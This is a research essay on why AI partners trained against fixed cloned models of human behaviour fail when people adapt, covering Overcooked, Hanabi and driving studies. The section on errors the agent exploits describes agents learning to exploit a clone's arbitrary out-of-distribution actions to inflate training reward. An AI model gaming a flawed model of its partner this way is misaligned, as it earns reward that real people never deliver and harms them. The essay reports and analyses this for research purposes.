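# Why AI plans built on a fixed model of human behaviour fail when people adapt

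## Planning with a fixed model of a person

An AI agent that works alongside people needs to predict what they will do next. Designers often record people doing a task, fit a model of their behaviour to the recordings, and train the agent to be the best possible partner for that model. The model then stays fixed, but people watch the agent and change what they do. After a while, the agent may be working with someone quite unlike the partner it trained for.

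For example, a person and an agent might be carrying onions around a ring-shaped kitchen. Recordings of earlier cooks show that most people walk clockwise, and the agent has learned to do the same, which keeps the two from meeting head-on. After a few minutes, the person realises that the agent doesn't stop for anyone and starts avoiding it, doubling back or taking the other side of the ring whenever it comes close. The recordings don't show this behaviour because those cooks never shared the kitchen with the agent. So the agent keeps leaving room for someone walking clockwise and gets in the person's way.

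The case is invented, but Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a similar kitchen for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* and watched people learn an agent's habits and keep out of its way.

### The Overcooked kitchen

Overcooked is a video game in which players run a kitchen together under a time limit. Carroll and colleagues simplified it to a grid on which two cooks move one tile at a time. Each cook has six actions: up, down, left, right, wait, and "interact", whose effect depends on the tile the cook is facing. To make a soup, the cooks take three onions from a dispenser, put them in a pot, and let them cook for 20 time steps. One of the cooks then puts the soup in a dish and carries it to the serving area. Each soup served gives both players a reward of 20, and the researchers scored teams over 400-step episodes. Onions and dishes never run out, so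 teams are limited only by time and floor space.

Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchen layouts, most of them meant to make coordination hard. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily collide. In Coordination Ring, which the case above is based on, they have to travel between opposite corners without blocking each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook has a part of the work that suits their side of the room. Forced Coordination splits the kitchen so that neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the good but unobvious strategy is to pass onions across the counter instead of walking around it.

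All of these are common-payoff games, in which all players receive the same reward, so neither cook gains by obstructing the other. Any failure between person and agent therefore happens without a conflict of interest, which is a large part of this kitchen's appeal as a test.

### Policies, best responses and conventions

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's or a person's action, or the probabilities of actions, in each situation. Let A be the agent's policy, H the person's, and J(A, H) the average total reward the two earn in an episode. The best response to H is the policy A that maximizes J(A, H) when H is fixed.

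Nobody can write down H for a real person, so the designer substitutes M, a learned policy that does not change while the agent trains or plans against it. Carroll and colleagues made theirs by behaviour cloning, which means training a classifier to predict a person's recorded action from the situation. They then put the clone inside the environment and treated its choices as part of the dynamics, like the time a soup takes to cook. This turns a two-player problem into a one-player problem, which ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) can handle. The agent learns a policy that does well on J(A, M), but the team's actual reward is J(A, H), and training does not account for the difference between the two.

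Self-play uses no human data. The designer trains an agent with copies of itself as partners. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) defines self-play as one policy controlling all the agents and interacting with itself. The resulting agents work very well with copies of themselves, but in the 2019 experiments they did worse with people than an agent trained with the clone.

Conventions are part of the problem. A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if both partners follow it. The philosopher David Lewis introduced this form of the idea in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of driving on the right in the United States, and contrasts it with eating and sleeping, which everybody also does but could not have settled differently. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) uses the example of greetings, where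 a handshake, a bow and a kiss on the cheek all work, provided that the group settles on one.

In Overcooked, the need for three onions is a rule of the task, while the direction of travel around the ring is a convention. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) bases a learning method on this distinction, because people keep their task skills when they change partners and keep their conventions when they start a new task with the same partner. Self-play does not reward an agent for choosing conventions that a person would recognise. Carroll and colleagues mention agents for the card game Hanabi that came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. In Coordination Ring, their own self-play agents usually expected movement in one direction, either clockwise or counterclockwise, for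 a given part of the job. People had no such preference, and the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave way.

A failed convention is easy to confuse with distribution shift, a difference between the situations or behaviour met in training and those met in use. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) separate the two with a small guessing game. One player sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of several buttons. A numbered bulb then lights up, and its number is odd for one animal and even for the other, whichever button the player pressed. The second player can identify the animal from the number alone, so the pair doesn't need to agree on a convention. Agents trained in self-play still failed with unfamiliar partners, because in training they had seen only the bulbs lit by the buttons their own partner preferred. An agent trained as the best response to a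 partner who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

The same researchers then tested how much of the failure in Overcooked has this simpler cause. They trained ten agents separately in self-play and paired them off. The agents averaged 163 points with their own copies and 59 with each other in Counter Circuit, and 214 and 96 in Coordination Ring. The researchers then repeated the training, but started episodes from situations that had come up when mismatched agents played together. Scores between separately trained agents rose to 140 in Counter Circuit and 198 in Coordination Ring. Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations, more than incompatible conventions, explain most of the failures. That is hard to dispute for Forced Coordination, where the gap between scores with copies and scores with other agents fell from 61 points to 8. In Coordination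 Ring the gap fell only from 118 points to 71, and one would expect disagreements over which way to go around a ring to persist. The experiment also paired agents only with other agents, none of which could change its policy during a game in response to its partner.

### What a wrong expectation costs

Agents trained largely against other AI agents have done well against human experts at Go, Dota and StarCraft, even though such players were unfamiliar to them. Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to explain why this unfamiliarity did so little harm. In both, the agent first chooses left or right, and then the person chooses left or right.

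One tree is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The agent assumes that the person will choose whichever answer leaves the agent with the least. Going left would then give it less than 3, so it goes right, where the worst answer gives it 3. The person mistakenly chooses the other answer, and the agent gets 7.

The other tree is a common-payoff game. The agent assumes that the person will choose the move that is best for both of them, so it goes left, where both would get 8 if the person then went right. The person instead goes left, and both get 1, the lowest payoff in the tree.

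Let u(a, h) be the agent's payoff when it makes move a and the person answers h. An agent that plans for the worst follows the minimax rule, picking the move whose lowest payoff over all answers, min u(a, h), is highest. Its actual payoff can exceed the one it planned on but never fall below it. An agent that expects the person to give whichever answer is best for it picks the move whose highest payoff, max u(a, h), is highest. Its actual payoff can fall below the one it planned on but never exceed it.

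This protection comes from minimax play, though, not from competition itself. Albrecht and Stone (2017) note in their survey, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, that real players have limitations and that a program which knows them can get better results than minimax. Such a program relies on a prediction instead of minimax's guarantee, so it can lose if the prediction is wrong, in chess as well as in the kitchen.

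Unlike both planners in the trees, an agent with a fixed human model expects whatever answer its model predicts, good or bad, so the person's actual answer can be better or worse than it expects. Suppose the agent in the common-payoff tree has an accurate model of the person who turns left. It will avoid the left branch and accept something below 8 on the right. Now suppose this person learns and would answer correctly from now on. The payoff of 8 is available, but the agent still avoids the left branch and never gets it. The team's score does not drop, so anyone who looks only at scores would not notice the missed payoff.

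### Why a real person departs from the model

Suppose the model predicts a clockwise turn and the person turns the other way. There are three quite different possible causes, and this one observation isn't enough to tell them apart.

A model fitted to pooled recordings describes the average behaviour of the people in them, so it can be wrong about an individual cook's habits and tastes. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a version of Overcooked that includes tomatoes. A person who dislikes onions collects only tomatoes, but the agent adds onions anyway, and the resulting mixture matches no order and earns nothing. That agent had trained with a pool of simulated partners, not with a model of recorded people, but an agent using a model of an average cook who likes onions would ruin the soup in the same way.

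The model may instead have been wrong about everyone from the start. Carroll and colleagues had only about 16 recorded games for each floor plan. Their clones sometimes got stuck repeating one action, such as walking into each other, until the researchers added a rule that made a stuck clone take a random action. An agent that trains with a clone will learn to handle quirks like this even though they come from fitting the model, not from how people behave.

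The remaining possibility is that the person has changed because of the agent. The model may have been a fair description of the person at the start of the session but not by the end.

The timing of a model's wrong predictions is the best guide to whether they come from a personal habit, a fitting error or adaptation. Habits and fitting errors are both present from the first minute, but a habit belongs to one person, while a fitting error appears with everyone who reaches the same situation. Adaptation is absent at first, grows with exposure to the agent, and should take a different form with a different agent. More recordings of the same kind will shrink a fitting error, and recordings of the individual will capture a habit, but neither will show how people respond to an agent that did not exist when the recordings were made.

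In practice the causes are hard to separate. An agent trained on a bad model behaves oddly, and people have to work around its behaviour. Carroll and colleagues suspected that, in their own results, people's ability to adapt mainly helped the self-play agents, whose behaviour was hard to read, and did less for the agent trained on the clone, which required less adjustment. People also get better at a new game with practice, whoever their partner is, so an experimenter who sees them change over an hour has to rule out practice before attributing the change to the agent.

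### Reacting and adapting

A fixed model of a person can still react to the agent. A clone of a polite cook will step aside when the agent comes near, because its input includes the agent's position, but it cannot become more ready to step aside after repeated collisions. Here, a partner is static if its policy does not change in response to the agent, even though its actions may depend on the current situation, and adaptive if its policy changes in response to the agent's past behaviour.

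Albrecht and Stone give a formula for the simplest fixed case, a player with no memory. If P(a | history) is the probability that a player takes action a after everything observed so far, then for this player it equals P(a | latest observation). This suggests testing a person by putting them in the same situation early and late in the session. If the probabilities of their actions are the same, the person was reacting only to the latest observation all along. If the probabilities differ in a way that depends on what the agent did in between, the person has adapted.

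Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) ran something close to this test with drivers in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*. Participants shared a simulated road with an autonomous car that earned reward for avoiding collisions and for slowing the person down. The car chose its moves using a model in which the driver makes the best reply to the car at every encounter. If the car merges in front, the model predicts that the driver will brake, and it predicts the same braking every time after that. Each participant met the car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. They had first practised on the empty road until they reached expert scores, so ordinary practice is much less likely to explain later changes in their driving.

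At first people yielded to the car. By the last encounters, the 45 online participants, who picked their responses from a menu, chose to pass it significantly more often than in their first encounters. The 10 who drove with a wheel and pedals also got significantly further along the road. The roundabout was an exception for the online participants, who had rarely yielded there even at first. The car's model was useful for only a few encounters, even though it included people's responses to the car.

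These drivers scored points for making progress and the car was rewarded for preventing it, so they benefited from learning to ignore the car. A cook in Overcooked has no such motive. In a common-payoff game, people who adapt should more often be trying to help. Carroll and colleagues give an example from Cramped Room, as an impression rather than a measurement. After picking up a soup, the self-play agents kept to one particular path to the serving area even when a person was standing in it, and people learned to stay out of the way.

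A single unchanging rule can still describe a person who learns, provided that the rule takes the whole history as its input. A clone given only the present situation averages over a person's early and late behaviour, and even a clone with a memory would need recordings of people adapting to something like the agent in question. Carroll and colleagues modelled the person's policy as stationary. They acknowledged that real people learn as they play, and that the agent trained on their clone could not learn to take advantage of this because the clone never adapted. *NestRL* (2026) still lists the person's response to the agent among the things that most work in the field overlooks. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), which is about agents that adapt, used a fixed human clone as a partner in one of its evaluations before testing with real people.

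## Training an agent against a cloned human

Carroll and colleagues looked for the simplest agent that makes real use of data about people. They argued that if even a crude human model helped, better models should help more. Later papers call this method BR-BC, short for "best response to behavioural cloning", and still compare new methods with it.

### Two clones from one set of recordings

Carroll and colleagues recruited pairs of players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The pairs played each kitchen layout through a web page, for about 1,200 time steps a game. The researchers threw out games that ended early or in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could have earned alone (220 points in Cramped Room, for example). That left between 12 and 17 games for each layout, with few examples of people who couldn't or wouldn't work together.

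They then divided the games at random into two groups and fitted a clone to each. They used one clone, M, to train the agent and the other, the proxy human, only to test it. An agent that has merely learned the quirks of M should do worse with the proxy.

Both clones were small neural networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. Because they had so little data, the researchers chose 64 input numbers by hand instead of feeding in the whole kitchen. These included the positions of the other player, the nearest onion and the nearest pot relative to the cook. The network uses these numbers to compute a probability for each of the six actions. Fitting the clone M means minimising the average of −log M(h | s) over the recordings, where h is the action a person took in situation s. This raises the probability the clone gives to the actions people took.

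The researchers trained five networks on each group and picked one from each by hand so that the proxy would score slightly higher than M. A clone usually plays a little worse than the people it copies, and the researchers wanted the test to include that gap. When paired with copies of themselves, most clones scored about as well as an average person in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but well below that in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

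### The clone as part of the kitchen

Let T(s′ | s, a, h) be the probability that the kitchen goes from situation s to situation s′ when the agent takes action a and its partner takes action h. If the partner is the clone, the agent can average over what the clone might do:

T_M(s′ | s, a) = Σ_h M(h | s) · T(s′ | s, a, h)

The partner's action no longer appears on the left, which leaves the one-player problem described earlier. The agent looks for the policy

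A_M = argmax_A J(A, M), with J(A, M) = E[R_1 + R_2 + … + R_400],

where R_t is the team's reward at step t, and the clone draws its actions from M throughout. To search for A_M, the researchers used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps.

T_M stays the same from step 1 to step 400 of each game, and from the first training game to the last, so the problem PPO solves leaves out anything a person might learn from the agent.

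Training directly against M didn't work well in most layouts. The agents never learned to cook properly and let the clone collect the rewards alone. The researchers therefore started with self-play and moved over to the clone gradually. If w is the clone's share of the training games, the agent is maximizing

(1 − w) · J(A, A) + w · J(A, M)

while w rises from 0 to 1. In Cramped Room, w stayed at 0 for the first 500,000 steps and reached 1 at 3 million. Forced Coordination needed no self-play, since an idle agent there earns nothing. The agents also got small extra rewards for useful steps such as putting an onion in a pot, and the researchers reduced these to zero during training.

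The gradual shift did not solve the problem in every case. From one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, the trained agent still left most of the hard work to its partner.

### A planner that got stuck

An agent can also use a human model without any reinforcement learning, by searching ahead. Carroll and colleagues built a planner that searches on two levels, over goals such as "get an onion" and over the single moves that lead to them. At every move, it uses the model to predict what the partner will do. To keep the search small enough, they made every partner deterministic, always taking its most probable action. Even then, the search was feasible in only two of the five layouts.

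They compared it with a planner that has no human model. The planner works out the best joint plan for both cooks, makes its own first move, and replans based on what the partner did. It did very well with a copy of itself and badly with the proxy human, apparently because it kept planning for a partner that moved with perfect efficiency, while the proxy was much slower.

Giving the human-aware planner the proxy itself as its model was enough to raise the score. When the planner was given M instead and tested with the proxy, the two often got stuck in loops for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing.

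A small error can cause this. Suppose M predicts that the partner will step away from the pot, so the planner waits, but the proxy stays put. If nothing else in the kitchen has changed, the planner makes the same prediction and waits again, and the proxy stays put again because it always does the same thing in the same situation. A real cook would presumably get tired of this and walk around. The loop requires both a wrong model and a partner who never tries anything else, so these scores probably exaggerate how much the same error would hurt performance with a person.

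### Results with the proxy human

The researchers used all five layouts for the agents trained by reinforcement learning, with five training runs per method and 100 test games per run. Besides self-play, they included population-based training, here with three agents that trained with one another while altered copies of the best periodically replaced the weakest.

Both kinds of agent scored very highly with partners from their own training, but with the proxy human they struggled to match even a plain clone of human play in the agent's role. The agent trained against M did better than those agents and the clone. A good partner therefore need not behave like the average cook, since the clone also copies people and copying can't explain the improvement.

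Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent directly against the proxy. If P is the proxy and A_P is this agent, then the difference

J(A_P, P) − J(A_M, P)

estimates what it costs to have trained on the wrong clone. The agent trained against M got closer to A_P's score than the self-play agents did, but a gap remained. A_P itself scored below what self-play agents earn with each other, because the proxy's own mistakes limit what any partner can achieve.

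Some of the difference showed in how the agents played. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, and would wait for a soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. The agent trained against M used both pots. In Coordination Ring, it kept to the shorter path when carrying a dish to a finished soup, but tended to go along with the other cook's choice of route when carrying onions. The researchers call this adaptive, but in this report's terms it is a fixed policy that reacts well.

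Carroll and colleagues themselves raised another possible explanation for the improvement. The clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so an agent that trains with it gets into more kinds of situations. The agent may have improved because of this variety, whether or not the clone resembles a person. They thought this unlikely for two reasons. Population-based training should also make agents more robust, yet agents trained that way failed too. Planners, which can plan from any situation, also showed the same broad pattern. The first argument is weak when the population has three members. The starting-state experiments by Gessler and colleagues later showed that unfamiliar situations can account for much of the trouble in these kitchens.

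Carroll and colleagues suggested training one agent on many layouts to find out. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, report a similar test in a simpler task, where two agents must meet at either of two goals. An agent trained by self-play on many goal positions coped with new positions. But when its partner was new as well, it scored about half as much as an agent that had also trained with a varied population of partners. So at least in that task, training in many situations doesn't make up for a narrow range of partners.

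### Sixty people

The user study had 60 participants, again from Mechanical Turk. Each played with just one agent, trained by self-play, by population-based training or against M. This between-subjects design prevents habits picked up with one agent from carrying over to another. Everyone played all five layouts in the same order.

The agent trained against M, the cloned human, earned more than the agents trained by self-play and population-based training in three layouts, and about as much as the better of them in the remaining two. An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the spread inside them, gave F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01 for the effect of the agent. In pairwise comparisons, the agent trained against M beat the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-based agent (p < .01). In some layouts it earned more with people than people had earned with each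 other.

The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. The researchers discarded 41 games, some because the recording was broken and many because the participant wasn't trying to cook. These people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see where it would break, since they knew it was an AI. When the uncooperative games are included, the effect falls to F(2,250) = 4.10, and the advantage over self-play just misses significance (p = .06). The paper reports p < .01 for that F value too, but the correct value is about .018. The degrees of freedom imply that the test treated every game as an independent observation, though up to five came from the same person, which tends to make p-values too small.

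Removing those games from a study of teamwork was reasonable. But a participant who blocks the agent to see what happens is responding to the agent, and nobody in the original recordings had any reason to behave like that.

### Why the advantage was smaller with people

The clone-trained agent outperformed the self-play agents by less when paired with people than when paired with the proxy human. Unlike the proxy, people adapt to their partner, and Carroll and colleagues guess that this narrowed the gap by helping the self-play agents most.

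That explanation is plausible, but the study wasn't designed to test it, and there are at least two others. The training clone and the proxy were the same kind of network, trained on recordings from the same pool, so the clone was almost certainly closer to the proxy than to any participant, as the researchers acknowledge. They also improved the training settings after the user study and reran only the simulations, so the two sets of results come from different agents.

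One measurement that seems to bear on the question is how well different models predicted what the participants did. M and the proxy did decently, and the self-play agents did poorly. But these figures are averages over all the games, so they would hide the change if people had begun like the clone and drifted away from it. Comparing the clone's errors early and late in each game, separately for each agent, would be more informative. Comparing whole games would not help much. Every participant played the layouts in the same order, so a change between the first game and the fifth could come from the new kitchen or from practice.

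Carroll and colleagues label their observations of people learning an agent's habits as speculation. The claim that the clone-trained agent can't take advantage of people's ability to adapt is better supported, because it follows directly from how the agent was trained.

A route through the kitchen might save time once the other cook knows to keep clear of it, but cause collisions until then. With a person, the time saved later might justify a few early collisions. The clone does not adapt, so the collisions would continue. An agent trained on J(A, M) will therefore reject the route, which is the right choice for the partner it trained with.

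The researchers suggested retraining the clone periodically on games between people and the current agent, adding human models to a population of training partners, or letting the agent choose among several human models during play. They also proposed modelling people as learners, using either networks with memory or an explicit model of how people learn.

### The same method in Hanabi

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) used the method as a baseline for the card game Hanabi, where the team builds five stacks of cards in ascending order, one per colour. Players see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on hints, and each hint uses one of a limited supply of tokens. A perfect game scores 25, and three wrong plays end the game with a score of 0.

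The researchers built proxy humans from 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games, taken from a website whose players follow a published set of conventions. They keep the proxies on their own server and released only 3,079 games to the public. Anyone entering the challenge registers in advance and gets 1,000 games with the proxies. The challenge tests how good a partner entrants can train from a small amount of human data.

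The proxies are more elaborate than the 2019 clones. When copies of a Hanabi clone played each other, they made three mistakes and scored zero in 11 to 18 percent of two-player games and 66 to 76 percent of three-player games. The researchers therefore trained each clone further in self-play, with a penalty for moving away from its original action probabilities. Zero scores fell to less than half a percent of games. In two-player games, the proxies still predicted the recorded human action 63 percent of the time, a few percentage points less often than the clones did.

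These are the average scores with the proxies for the agents that matter most here:

| Agent | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | none | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| Off-belief learning | none | 21.04 | not tested |
| Clone alone | public set | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to a clone | public set | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Best response to a clone | full set | 22.59 | 18.80 |
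| Another proxy human | full set | 22.76 | 20.86 |

The method works well with two players. The clone fitted to the public games plays very badly by itself, but an agent trained as its partner scores 19.41, almost twice as much as self-play. Among the agents restricted to the public data, only off-belief learning, which uses no human games, scores higher. It first trains an agent to take hints literally, then trains further agents that can each infer somewhat more from them.

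The method falls behind in three-player games, where it came third among the six trained agents. DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training in Hanabi, scored 14.62 when its prompt described the players' conventions, though it played 100 games instead of 1,000. With three players, the agent trains with two clones at once and the whole team shares the same three permitted mistakes, so a poor clone probably does more damage.

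Fitting the clone to the full set of games closes much of the gap. The two-player score rises to 22.59, about what two proxies score together. But the clone and the proxies were fitted to the same collection of games, which explains some of this agreement. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) had earlier tested an agent of the same type with real players. The agent outscored human experts when playing with a range of unfamiliar people, but experts kept a clear lead when playing with other experts.

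The agents also show that a best response need not act much like a person. Dizdarević and colleagues report that the two-player clone fitted to the public games picked the recorded human action 46 percent of the time. The agent trained as its partner did so only 25 percent of the time, but it was a far better teammate than the clone.

### What a fixed proxy can measure

Testing with people is slow and expensive, and participants vary from group to group. A cloned proxy can play a thousand games with every new agent under identical conditions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) traces the use of clones in place of people back to the 2019 Overcooked study and describes it as increasingly common. Zhang and colleagues, for example, tested with both a cloned proxy and people.

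Let H_0 be a person's policy when they first meet agent A, and H_n their policy after n games with it. The proxy's error in predicting the team's score in a later game has two parts:

J(A, H_n) − J(A, P) = [J(A, H_0) − J(A, P)] + [J(A, H_n) − J(A, H_0)]

The first bracket depends on how well the proxy represents a newcomer, so more recordings and better models can shrink it. The second bracket is the change in the score as the person gets used to the agent, including any change from ordinary practice. Using a fixed proxy assumes this change is zero for every agent, however good the recordings are.

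People's adaptation can change which agent scores best. Suppose one agent earns 150 points with the proxy and another earns 130. After ten games with people, who learn as they play, the second agent earns 170 and the first only 155. The proxy test would still rank the first agent higher. It would also miss any drop in score that occurs when people learn to distrust an agent or work around it.

Dizdarević and colleagues point out that a network with fixed weights can still change its behaviour. Their proxies take the whole history of the game as input, so a strange hint early on can affect how a proxy responds to later ones. This is an advance on the Overcooked clones, which take only the present situation as input. But the history covers a single game, so a proxy starts its thousandth game with an agent just as it started the first. The proxies are also based on games between people who share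 one family of conventions. These games contain little evidence of what such players do when a partner keeps breaking those conventions, which is where the evidence would be most useful. The researchers say the ultimate validation would be to have people play with the proxies, which they leave to future work.

Even for newcomers, a proxy's overall accuracy can hide a missing habit. Fukushima and Puphal studied hints that point to a card other than the ones they touch. Plays that follow such a hint make up about 2 percent of all plays in the challenge's public games. They fail less often than expected from the hints' literal content, by 49 percentage points after colour hints and 40 after number hints. A proxy could miss this convention entirely with little effect on its overall prediction accuracy, but an agent that relied on the convention would play badly with that proxy.

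Testing an agent with real people doesn't necessarily show how it performs once they adapt to it. Zhang and colleagues had 73 participants play one 200-step game with each of six agents, in random order. Each game was half as long as those in the 2019 study. The team's agent earned the highest average score, and participants rated it the most likely to adapt to what they did. This is good evidence about first encounters, but participants who had just begun to understand one agent's habits were soon playing with another.

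## Errors the agent exploits before anyone adapts

An agent trained against a clone can fail with a person in their first minute together, before the person has learned anything about it. The clone is trained on recordings of people playing with each other, but the agent can bring about many situations that the recordings don't cover. In those situations, the clone's action probabilities are more or less arbitrary. If an arbitrary action happens to earn reward, reinforcement learning teaches the agent to provoke it. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) describes this as an incentive to exploit the human model's biases by exploring situations that people don't produce when they play together.

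### Help that no person gives

For example, in hypothetical recordings of one Overcooked kitchen, the player who serves a soup always fetches the dish too, and nobody ever leaves a dish on the counter beside the pot.

1. Early in training, the agent acts partly at random and puts a dish on that counter.
2. The clone has no recorded example of a dish there. Its network still produces probabilities, and they happen to favour picking up the dish and filling it.
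3. The soup goes out sooner than usual, so the training algorithm makes the agent more likely to leave dishes there.
4. The agent now creates this situation in most training games. The clone never changes, so it keeps helping, and the agent stops serving soup itself.
5. A person takes the clone's place. They are busy with onions and have no reason to think that the dish is meant for them. The soup sits in the pot while the agent lays out more dishes.

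Suppose the ordinary division of work earns 160 points with either the clone or the person, while the dish plan earns 200 with the clone and 120 with the person. The agent learns the dish plan in training, which raises its training score by 40 points but lowers its score with the person by 40.

More generally, let e(A) = J(A, M) − J(A, H) be the amount by which the clone M overstates what agent A will earn with a person whose policy H stays the same. If A_M is the best response to the clone and A_H the best response to the person, then

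J(A_H, H) − J(A_M, H) ≤ e(A_M) − e(A_H).

The left side is the score lost by training on the clone. The inequality holds because A_M scores at least as high with the clone as A_H does. A clone that understates every agent's score by 30 points does no harm, since the two errors cancel. Errors do harm when they inflate one policy's score more than another's, because an algorithm that maximizes J(A, M) tends to pick the policy with the more inflated score. Behaviour cloning keeps the clone's errors small only in recorded situations, so it does not limit e(A) for an agent that leads the clone into other situations.

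Clones behave badly in situations outside their recordings. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, put Overcooked clones in unusual situations where a person would easily see what to do, such as when a finished soup is on a counter. The clones did the sensible thing 21 percent of the time. Most of their mistakes would not help an agent that trains with them, but the agent can learn to exploit the few that would.

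### Keeping the agent close to human play

Hu, Wu and colleagues designed the Hanabi agent in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* to resist this kind of exploitation. They trained a clone of human players on about 235,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena. Two copies of the clone averaged 19.72 points out of 25. An agent trained as an ordinary best response to the clone averaged 23.19 when paired with it, which the researchers took as a sign that the agent might be overfitting to a weak partner. A good teammate would also raise the score, so the increase alone doesn't establish overfitting.

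Their remedy makes the agent pay for moves that people rarely make. It modifies Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps an estimate Q(τ, a) of the reward still to come if the agent takes action a after history τ. After each move, the algorithm updates the estimate:

Q(τ, a) ← r + γ · Q(τ′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, γ discounts later rewards, τ′ is the new history and a′ is the agent's next action. Ordinary Q-learning takes a′ to be the action with the highest estimate. The human-regularised version uses

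a′ = argmax_a [Q(τ′, a) + λ · log B(a | τ′)],

where B(a | τ′) is the probability the clone gives to the action. The agent picks its moves by the same rule. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so a rare move needs a higher estimate to win. The researchers set λ to 0.1. At that setting, a move the clone makes once in a thousand times must promise about 0.6 points more than a move it makes half the time. In the invented kitchen, the agent would leave a dish by the pot only if the apparent gain were large enough to cover the penalty. This makes exploitation more expensive without ruling it out.

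In the complete system, the researchers also replaced the clone as training partner. They combined it with search to make stronger players that still resembled people. These players averaged between 21.81 and 22.66 points when playing with copies of themselves, depending on how closely they kept to the clone's behaviour. The finished agent also simulated how play might continue during real games, to avoid disastrous moves in unfamiliar situations.

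With 56 players of mixed ability, the system averaged 17.18 points and the ordinary best response 16.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experts then played up to 20 games each, alternating between the two agents. They averaged 22.23 points with the new system and 21.21 with the ordinary one (p = 0.097), and reached a perfect score in 32 percent of games compared with 23 percent (p = 0.058). These results slightly favour the new system, but the researchers lacked the resources to test its parts separately, so nobody knows how much the modified update contributed. Twenty games might also be enough for an expert to learn both agents' habits, but the reported averages combine all the games, so they can't show whether that happened.

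Dizdarević and colleagues later used a similar penalty on their human proxies. But a strong penalty on the agent could lower its score, since their best response to a clone did well without playing much like a person.

### Assuming that people know what they are doing

Yang and colleagues tried to improve the clone's behaviour in situations the recordings didn't cover. A new neural network starts with random weights, which amounts to assuming that people act at random until the recordings show otherwise. They thought it safer to assume that people play closer to optimally than to randomly. They trained an agent by self-play on many kitchens, copied its weights into the clone, and then fitted the clone to recorded games. The clone could already make soup, so it only had to learn from the recordings how people fall short of good play.

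The test covered a family of about 10^13 possible kitchens. The researchers had data from one game in each of 40 kitchens and used half of it for fitting. The "people" in these games were a program whose settings the researchers fitted to real players or chose by hand. They used a simulated person partly because real participants would have adapted to the agent and complicated the comparison.

In the five test kitchens, copies of the ordinary clone never served a soup together. The model that started from self-play came much closer to the simulated person's score, yet the two models had almost the same prediction error by the usual measure. The simulated person waited on more than half of all steps, and the ordinary clone kept its error low mainly by predicting too many waits. A model can therefore predict actions well on average and still be useless as a training partner.

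Agents trained against the improved models scored highest with the simulated person in almost every test kitchen, though sometimes by a slim margin. The agent trained against the ordinary clone did worse than the one trained by self-play. That differs from the 2019 results, probably because the earlier clones received a short list of hand-chosen inputs, while the newer ones had to learn from the whole kitchen.

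Assuming that people are competent causes its own errors. A near-optimal partner might well pick up the dish beside the pot, since that would be efficient, and the agent would again learn to depend on the partner doing so. The prior replaces arbitrary guesses about people with optimistic ones, which is an improvement when the right move is obvious but doesn't help when a newcomer can't tell what the agent is trying to do.

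### Testing situations that average reward hides

An agent can have a very high average score and still have a serious weakness if the situation that exposes it is rare. To find such weaknesses, Knott and colleagues adapted unit tests, which programmers use to check one piece of behaviour at a time. Each test puts the agent in a chosen situation with a chosen partner and checks whether it makes the right move within a time limit. In some tests, the agent needs to use an onion or a dish lying on a counter. In others, a stubborn partner wants to get past, or the partner has stopped playing and the agent must take over the work.

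The researchers ran the tests in four new kitchens, with 50 runs each. No agent trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65 percent. A hand-written planner at its most capable settings passed 86 percent of the tests about the kitchen's state and 95 percent of those about handling a partner, so the tests were not unreasonably hard.

Test results and average reward often did not improve together. When the researchers started training games from situations in human recordings, the agents passed more tests, but their average reward with a separate set of human models stayed the same or fell. When the researchers replaced a population of 20 cloned partners with ten clones and ten planners, average reward rose considerably, but test results stayed about the same. That increase came entirely from one of the four kitchens, and half of the partners used to measure it were planners.

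Gessler and colleagues later found similar failures when they played with public demonstration agents from the 2019 study, including those trained with a human model. When a person left plates on several counters in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. They had learned little about kitchens in that state, so they could have failed this way even with a perfectly accurate clone.

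Their own experiment with varied starting situations went better, but it took them from games between mismatched agents rather than between people. Knott and colleagues had noted that situations from human games could be the wrong ones to prepare for if people play differently with an agent. They also tried testing with people early on, but individual differences were so large that they would have needed a huge number of participants.

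### A language model as the user

Developers now train chat assistants in much the same way. A language model plays the user and stays fixed while reinforcement learning changes the assistant. Most simulated users are ordinary assistant models told to behave like a person. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that models trained on the user's side of real conversations match people more closely.

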